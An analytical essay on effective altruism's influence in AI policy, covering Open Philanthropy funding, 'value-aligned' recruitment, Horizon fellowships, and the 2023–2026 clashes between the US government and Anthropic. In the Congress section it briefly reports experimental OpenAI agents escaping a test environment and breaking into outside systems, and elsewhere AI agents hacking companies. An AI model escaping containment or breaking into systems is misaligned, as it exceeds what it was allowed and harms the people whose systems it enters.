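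Some organisations have depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021, almost all of its funding. RAND, a much larger research organisation, received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a public warning that year about the risk of extinction from AI, had received $5.2 million.

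An official who consulted all three might have thought they were unconnected. RAND told Politico that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Even if both statements are true, Open Philanthropy could have chosen groups that already shared its concerns. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it also funded many groups that did not share them.

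### What "value-aligned" means

People in EA often call a good recruit or partner "value-aligned". The Centre for Effective Altruism, which helps coordinate the movement, has written about needing "talented and value-aligned people" and warned that less aligned newcomers could dilute the movement. MacAskill has used the term for donors who "share your values and general worldview". Some of the movement's central figures have therefore openly preferred people who share their outlook, though neither phrase specifies what to test for in an interview.

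Carla Zoe Cremer, who had been involved in EA since 2015, argued in 2020 that this preference would harm the movement in the long run. Nobody can be sure what does the most good, so the movement will make mistakes and needs people who notice them. A team that agrees on the basics gets more done in the short term, but its members probably also share blind spots.

Cremer also thought the preference reinforced itself, because the leaders of a few central organisations give out grants and choose applicants, often move between each other's organisations, and tend to favour people who think as they do. The movement prizes intelligence, so a member who questions an admired leader risks looking slow. Small criticisms are welcome and can improve a member's reputation, but someone who attacks the basic assumptions may seem not to "get it". People who feel out of place leave or never join. She wrote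 that other members had told her they shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding.

Cremer's evidence included a 2019 survey in which 81% of EA respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. She allowed that the movement's members might be right, but suspected that selection, shared reading or groupthink had played a part. Self-selection could account for much of the gap, since a movement devoted to getting the best results will attract people who judge acts by their results. Cremer said that her account rested mostly on her own experience and that better data was scarce.

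In *What actually is “value-alignment”?* (2023), an anonymous group of members argued more specifically that “value-alignment” sounds neutral but usually means agreement with a package of views that the movement's core institutions promote. They listed utilitarianism, longtermism (the belief that improving the far future is a key moral priority), treating beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in, and choosing causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. They also listed an approach to existential risk that puts great value on humanity's potential to populate the cosmos. A person could want to do as much good as possible and still reject nearly all of these views.

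One reader replied that people who use "value-aligned" this way are misusing it. By this reader's definition, someone is value-aligned if they would make some personal sacrifice to help others and believe that helping more is better than helping less. Even a socialist who sabotages foreign aid shipments would qualify, as long as he thought this was the best way to help and would switch to "working on AI alignment" if he changed his mind about the facts.

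The definition describes screening for values alone, but the example also assumes that a well-meaning person who got the facts right would end up working on AI alignment. A recruiter who assumes the same may take doubts about AI risk as a sign of bad values. Another reader made a similar complaint, pointing out that people bring in unconnected ideas even when they think they mean only the two central values.

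The package goes further, because it includes causal beliefs and standards of evidence as well as values. It doesn't include policies such as licensing AI developers, so hiring by it is still some way from conclusion screening. But officials also want to know whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If a group hires only people who already think it could, and then tells a minister that its staff agree on the danger, it has screened for the conclusion it is presenting, even if those staff disagree about licensing.

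A long-time staff member of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity in the movement, agreed that relying on such a vague concept "has some major costs". The staff member had been judged unfavourably on it, and thought the reasons included having mostly non-EA friends, working remotely, and taking several years to fully accept utilitarianism, longtermism and AI safety as priorities. If the last of these mattered, colleagues had treated slowness to accept a conclusion as a lack of commitment. However, the staff member had no better system to propose and thought the existing one might be roughly the best available.

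There is a good case for caring about recruits' values. The director of a five-person charity that advises ministers on AI risk can't read every memo or sit in on every meeting, and has no sales figures to show whether an analyst is doing well. An analyst who shares the charity's goals will drop a failing project without being told, but one who mainly wants her next job to be at an AI company may favour projects that would impress such a company. Cremer accepted much of this and compared the alternative to having to debate the scientific method over and over with colleagues.

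This argument doesn't require staff to agree about AI. The charity could hire someone who badly wants to prevent disasters but doubts that AI will cause one. She might frustrate colleagues planning a campaign but be very useful for checking a report before a minister reads it. The anonymous critics similarly wanted organisations to seek out people with heretical views who could sincerely argue the opposing case, and to prefer subject experts for research posts even when a less expert candidate seemed more aligned.

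### What organisations ask of applicants

The published criteria of AI policy programmes are mostly milder than the internal debate suggests. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which trains researchers, describes its Washington fellows as coming from varied professions and academic disciplines. It also invites any reader to recommend people they know. People tend to know others like themselves, so referrals can make a group more uniform even if nobody asks candidates what they believe.

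Some of the movement's events have been more selective. Cremer described an annual forum where representatives of the central organisations met to coordinate. Not everyone could attend, and she found few reports of its decisions.

Open Philanthropy advertised a fellowship of its own in *Technology Policy Fellowship* and said it was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity. It described this as one difference from two established programmes, TechCongress and one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Like those programmes, it would also consider how well applicants suited policy work.

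A preference for that focus would favour people who believe the long-term dangers of AI are serious, because few others make a career of studying them. In the same way, an institute that hires people who study flavoured cigarettes will attract people who worry about them. Someone could still share the focus and think that the risks were small or that regulation would make them worse.

None of these criteria requires applicants to support a particular law. But the evidence needed to determine how much screening takes place is mostly private. Organisations don't publish their interview notes, their reasons for rejecting grant applications, or rejected candidates' views on AI. Without these, an outsider can show that the movement valued agreement, but not how many capable people it turned away for disagreeing.

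### The Horizon fellowships

Two press investigations have looked at how the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people in the US government. Horizon trains experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the executive branch.

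Congress has few such experts of its own. As of October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Republican who has been active on AI safety, was about to hire the first.

*2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon's listing for its 2026 fellowships, has no requirement about beliefs on AI risk. Horizon told applicants that it wanted people "passionate about making a difference" and valued "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than formal credentials". Competitive candidates would generally have expertise in their area of technology, which could come from study outside a degree, but they didn't need policy experience.

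Applicants first send a CV and short answers about their motivations and experience, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), a website that lists fellowships and grants. Those who pass this stage then do a paid work test and a series of interviews. Horizon grades the written material blind, which should reduce favouritism towards well-known names, but the grader can still learn an applicant's opinions if, for example, she writes that she wants to prevent an AI catastrophe.

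Horizon's 2026 listing appeared on EA's opportunities board. Advertising there will attract like-minded applicants even if the selectors have no interest in their views. Horizon's advertising also reached people outside the movement. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) encouraged the university's students and recent graduates to apply for the following year's places.

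Politico raised the question of screening in 2023. At the time, Open Philanthropy was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Their hosts included senators Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. Todd Young, another Republican senator, had a Horizon fellow who specialised in biosecurity. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.

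But Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that described the fellowship differently. The document said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect candidates to share a particular worldview. By the time Politico published its article, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the wording about shared interests.

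The document and Zwetsloot's statement could both be true. A programme can look for people interested in catastrophic risks without requiring them to think a catastrophe likely, and Horizon may have changed its policy after it became independent. Levine said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". But an official who compared the 2022 wording with the 2023 denial would have some reason to ask what happened in the interviews.

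The critics Politico quoted worried more about money and disclosure than about hiring. Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Levine replied that financial gain did not motivate Open Philanthropy or its grantees. Heinrich's office said that the senator decided policy himself and that senior staff supervised his fellow.

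The programme's community of fellows and alumni passed 100, according to Opportunity Desk (2026), up from about 85 the year before. In 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows.

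These placements show that Horizon has access to both parties, which would be hard to get if every Republican office saw it as a Democratic project. But the fellows could still be politically similar, and their hosts could still disbelieve what the fellows say about AI risk. An office short of technical staff might accept a free expert even if it finds the expert's worldview odd.

The Examiner was interested in export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau responsible for them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped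 with it. Many people who worry about China's military want such controls for their own reasons, so Banks might have introduced the same bill without any help.

Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that host organisations decide what fellows work on. A source close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of EA's ideas and had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments or against heavy regulation. If so, Horizon can't have been screening strictly for belief in those arguments or support for heavy regulation. But the source's impression came from socialising with fellows, which is weaker evidence than a survey.

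Horizon's statement about its donors is hard to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of US tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to the institute from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $17.4 million, or 58% of the total, came through three charities that pass on money for other donors, whom the summary doesn't name. Those donors could be conservatives or friends of Moskovitz. Horizon also says it accepts no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, a website about grants. That rules out direct payments from AI companies, but not gifts from people who got rich investing in them.

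### How alike the members are

About 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey by the effective altruism movement's online forum leaned left. Forlini reports that they were also 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. The survey covers people who identify with the movement and chose to answer, and many of them may care more about malaria or factory farming than AI, so we can't infer from it the politics of the people who brief governments on AI risk.

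Knowing that members of the field share left-wing politics also does little to help an official predict what they will recommend on AI. Export controls, for example, appeal to both effective altruists and national security hawks on the right. An official judging the field's claims about AI would learn more from knowing how many members started out sceptical and changed their minds after looking at the evidence, and how many joined because they already believed in the danger.

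In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field produces and spreads its ideas. They argued that overlapping groups interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". After examining online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions, they concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who write there, and enter a competition that rewards work on the same questions. Even if nobody rejects her for her opinions, she will meet few people who think these are the wrong questions.

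This is close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community. Ahmed and colleagues explain how people could come to agree without an employer screening them. Their account can't show what share of the field holds each belief, or how many members would have reached the same beliefs elsewhere.

### Where AI risk advocates disagree

Some people who worry about AI come from outside this community. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that many officials had been working on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. He rejected the idea that the movement had duped them. By then, Beall ran Gladstone AI, a company that offered AI education and testing to governments and said it had taken no philanthropic funding. His concern is therefore better evidence of the danger than a philanthropic grantee's would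 be, although his company has a commercial interest in AI testing.

RAND also employs critics of the movement. Marek Posard, a sociologist there, told VentureBeat that neither EA nor its opposite, effective accelerationism, was "particularly helpful" to AI policy, because both rested on a small group's assumptions about the world. He also said that RAND valued diversity of thought and that it would be hard to push an ideology there. An official who dismissed everything from RAND as the movement's view would overlook people like him.

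Other researchers object to the emphasis on catastrophe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that it could distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Commentators often describe this as a split between an "AI ethics" camp and an "alignment" camp, but many people hold some views from each. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the split a false binary built on stereotypes of both sides.

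AI also faces populist opposition, which the writer Jasmine Sun described in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi. These opponents see AI as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power, and in the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. They may want strict rules for AI companies as much as effective altruists do, but their motives differ, and they have little reason to defer to a movement with billionaire backers.

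The advocates most worried about extinction disagree about what to do. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some want an immediate halt to all work on superintelligent AI, while others mainly want the public to realise that time may be running out. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has complained that many EA institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause, because they could lose influence with AI companies. If she is right, the field's funders have favoured one strategy over another among people who all accept that the danger is real.

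Ties to AI companies have become one of the most bitter subjects of dispute. Jacobin reports that many effective altruists criticise safety research for making AI more capable, and that Anthropic has disillusioned some people within the movement. In November 2026, Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to the companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and called on humanists to take over the lead. AI Frontiers, which published that article, has also published an essay by Dan Hendrycks warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded.

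Hendrycks's essay attacks a moral view that the anonymous critics called central to the movement's orthodoxy, so past funding evidently hasn't bought his agreement on everything. But he and the people he criticises mostly agree that AI could kill everyone. An official can learn something from their disagreement about whom to trust with AI, because they plainly aren't all repeating the same position. She would learn more about whether the danger is real from someone like Beall, or from a sceptic with no stake in the field who changed their mind after looking at the evidence.

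## How governments have treated AI risk advocates, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments' treatment of people who warn about advanced AI changed far more than those people's beliefs or funders did. The sharpest change followed an election in the United States, and the new officials may have been reacting to the advocates' worldview or to something else.

### A welcome in London and Washington

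In April 2023 the British investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to build "God-like AI". Two months later, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put him in charge of a new £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Its advisory board included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised that year's warning about the risk of human extinction from AI, became one of its first partners.

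In November, Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to little beyond further cooperation.

Hogarth's appointment is weak evidence of credibility, because ministers knew his views when they chose him. Most of the governments that signed had no part in choosing Britain's advisers, so their signatures are stronger evidence, although a government can sign a vague text out of politeness.

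In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Politico later reported that RAND had helped draft the order. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of CSET and had held senior posts in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), while at the White House he used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called these ties a conflict of interest.

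The advocates had access to Biden's government, but their influence is harder to judge. An administration that wanted to oversee AI would naturally hire people who shared that goal, and it might have issued a similar executive order without them.

### Objections from career staff

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Anonymous sources said the staff feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still appointed him head of AI safety the following month.

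This is the episode from these years that most resembles Doberstein's experiments. The objectors were career officials rather than politicians from the other party, and they objected to a perceived ideology. A friendly administration was in power at the time, so partisanship can't easily explain their objections.

Still, the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people objected. The sources said the choice came directly from Raimondo, so some staff may have resented political interference in a technical agency. Christiano was also well qualified, having helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which most AI companies now use. If staff accepted his expertise and still doubted his objectivity, their complaint was about his aims.

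### The reversal in Washington

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's main adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He claimed the company exaggerated the dangers of AI to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of commercial self-interest, and he could have made the same accusation against a company whose staff had no shared philosophy.

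Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working more closely with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the company announced a deal to supply all three branches of government.

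### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began to turn against Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, when it told the company to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.

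On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was dangerous and that the military couldn't do without it.

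Amodei refused. The Pentagon's top official for research and technology then called him "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. On 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then accused the company in a post on X of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to "strong-arm" the military (reproduced in *Department of War*, a thread on the effective altruism movement's forum). He also promised that "the ideological whims of Big Tech" would never hold American troops hostage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

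Anthropic went to court, and two courts reached different conclusions about the government's motives. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin doubted that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, because it had kept negotiating for a contract after announcing the ban.

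The other case concerned a separate designation under a broader law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, and held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation". The majority wrote that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open insistence on its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

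Neither court blamed Anthropic's worldview or its hiring, but the company's values may have mattered indirectly. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values", while Hegseth said other vendors had never raised the issue. A company whose leaders cared less about the dangers of AI might have signed. If so, its shared worldview led Anthropic to refuse, and the refusal led to the ban, even if no official decided that Anthropic's claims about AI were less believable.

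The government's supporters also defend the ban without mentioning effective altruism. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, made an argument that could apply to any supplier: a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't build itself into military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

The government's treatment of Anthropic is an imperfect guide to how it sees the rest of the policy community. Anthropic advocates for AI safety, but unlike a charity that writes briefings, it also develops and sells AI products and so has contracts it can refuse.

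### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Accounts differ on whether he started the job. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

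The White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited by MeriTalk. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) also mentions a lack of internal vetting. None of these accounts reports any objection to Burns's views on AI risk or to effective altruism. The timing also fits a quarrel with Anthropic, whose products Trump had banned less than two months earlier.

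Burns's removal shows that people can lose a post over an association even when officials don't examine their beliefs. Commerce had evidently considered him suitable, and his knowledge of testing AI models presumably hadn't changed when the White House noticed his CV. If a policy community draws many of its experts from a few companies, a government's dispute with one company could disqualify a large share of the community's candidates.

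Fall also left early, resigning in July, although a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). His departure is a reason not to blame all of the centre's troubles on hostility towards Anthropic.

### The campaign of September 2026

By September 2026, AI agents had hacked several outside companies. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

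At about the same time, a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told Fox News that the movement and its safety campaign grew out of a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Sacks, by then an outside adviser, called groups linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 16 September another account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump and wrote in the caption that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the posts as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

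The following week, a memo accusing the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) says the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP article, calls it "a White House memo". Curi and Caputo's description is probably better, because they obtained the document and are more specific about its author. If so, the memo shows what an ally thought would persuade Trump, which may differ from what his officials believed.

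The adviser wrote that the movement puts "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare, and listed abortion and veganism among its associations. The adviser also named Amodei as one of the people who had built the movement's network. The evidence included the marriage of Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, to a man who once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety.

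Both Amodeis reject the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology, and Dario Amodei has said repeatedly that he isn't a member. But people can be seen as aligned with a movement without being members. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, which made the label easy to apply, and the memo's author didn't need to show that Amodei shared the beliefs it listed.

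### What caused the hostility

Effective altruism alone does not easily explain how officials treated Anthropic. The Pentagon cleared the company for secret work and then, in July 2025, offered it up to $200 million, although *Time* had reported its links to the movement by 2024. Those links were the same in February 2026, but by then the company had refused to drop its limits on military use.

Party politics explains more. Curi and Caputo report that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and Biden-era liberals. Trump called the company "woke". On the day of the ban, Democratic senator Chris Coons defended its two limits as "commonsense policies" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). The memo's references to abortion and veganism look designed to make AI safety seem like another liberal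 cause.

People outside the Republican Party dislike the movement too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues from the left, in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. Republican critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement is too liberal.

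Some of the hostility was personal. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes part of Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon to mutual dislike. A White House official also complained that Anthropic communicated badly. A different chief executive with the same beliefs might have kept the Pentagon's business, or at least lost it with less public conflict.

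The quarrel with Anthropic explains the ban and Burns's removal well, but not why the Pentagon attacked effective altruism as a whole seven months later. That campaign came within days of prominent calls to slow AI down, which suggests that officials mainly wanted to prevent regulation. Forlini interprets it this way, and points to the administration's fears of losing ground to China and of a stock market fall.

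Opposition to regulation also came before the quarrel. In February 2025, a year before the ban, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. The Pentagon was then about to start using versions of Claude built for national security work.

Trump dismissed the danger itself, no matter who described it. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also called for slower development, and the administration could have accepted the warning from them if it had objected only to the advocates' worldview. Recruiting more widely would have done the advocates little good with a president who had already decided that their main claim was a hoax.

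The memo about Amodei had a passage on "the Anthropic knot", but no similar memo circulated about Altman or Hassabis. Amodei may have been singled out partly for his worldview, but he had also fought the Pentagon in public and sued the government. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

Opposition to regulation probably explains the timing of the campaign, and the feud with Anthropic explains why it centred on Amodei. The movement's uniformity seems to have made the attack easier, because a network of relatives, former colleagues and shared funders looks like a plot, while a claim that a thousand unconnected researchers are wrong is less persuasive. To that extent the advocates' recruitment did hurt them, although more by making them easier to attack than by giving officials a reason to do so.

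### Lost access and remaining influence

Anthropic's standing with the administration partly recovered while the ban was in force. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company limited access to about 40 organisations. Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was soon using it despite the Pentagon's warning about the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. In late August, Lin observed that the government was still discussing work with the company on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

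Bessent and Wiles could take an interest in Anthropic's model without sharing the company's worldview or even trusting its word, because the model could find flaws that specialists could check for themselves. The dispute over military use, by contrast, concerned Anthropic's judgment about what AI should be allowed to do, and officials who disliked the company had no reason to defer to that judgment.

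The conflict continued despite this contact. In June, after Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, which led it to take Mythos and a second model, Fable, offline. Axios described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could later extend to other AI companies. Although the administration had promised to free AI from regulation, it had used a power much like one that many AI risk advocates had asked for, and had applied it to the company most associated with them.

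Trump also signed an executive order early that month inviting companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give early access, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*. Advocates had for years wanted governments to test models before release.

Officials had a new and obvious reason to act, because Mythos could help people break into banks, so the advocates do not deserve all the credit for this. Their earlier work may have mattered because it had left the government with a testing centre and relationships with AI companies. But the United States might have built both quickly without them once the danger was plain.

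The centre lost much of its independence. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government was still testing models, but outsiders could no longer see the results. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

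### Congress and the public

Members of Congress had their own reasons to worry about AI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Moran later advertised for a dedicated AI adviser. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act the same day as Lieu's bill. He has also called for Congress to make CAISI permanent.

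Wang (2026) argues in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that this activity was planned. Writing in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, he notes that Anthropic is Obernolte's largest campaign contributor and Lieu's second largest. An open letter from 1,300 AI company employees was published on 28 July, and Wang traces the two nonprofits that helped organise it to people and funders connected with effective altruism.

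The ties Wang describes are relevant to how many independent voices were calling for a slowdown, but they don't show that the movement caused the bills. Lieu's press release cited the escaped agents, which OpenAI, not an advocacy group, had disclosed. The letter came out five days after both bills. Donations might still have made the two congressmen more willing to act, although companies often give to legislators who already agree with them.

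By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Democrat Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law.

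The September campaign evidently didn't stop Congress from working on the subject. It is harder to tell whether the campaign deterred Republicans. The July bills had Republican sponsors and the December proposals had mainly Democratic ones, but the December proposals were also more demanding, and there are too few of either to establish a trend. Advocates who had lost the White House's support could still find allies in Congress, though none of those allies' proposals had yet become law.

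Public opinion is even less useful for judging the campaign. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign began, but a single poll can't show growth. If concern did rise, the hacking incidents and the warnings from AI companies' own leaders could explain it, since both came before the posts about effective altruism.

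The poll also didn't measure trust in the movement. Someone might fear AI because of films or the news about OpenAI's agents, and have no opinion of effective altruists or a low one. But the poll does suggest that a politician who wanted to act on AI risk could appeal to plenty of voters without praising the people who had raised the subject first.

### Britain, the EU and the UN

Governments outside the United States had less reason to take sides in an American feud. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. A month later a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. The panel covers far more than catastrophic risk, so its creation is only weak evidence that governments believed the advocates.

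The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a duty that took effect in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had lobbied for the law to cover such models. Many other groups wanted this too, often because they were worried about bias or copyright, and the release of ChatGPT during the negotiations made the models hard to ignore. The institute may therefore have been one of several influences on the result.

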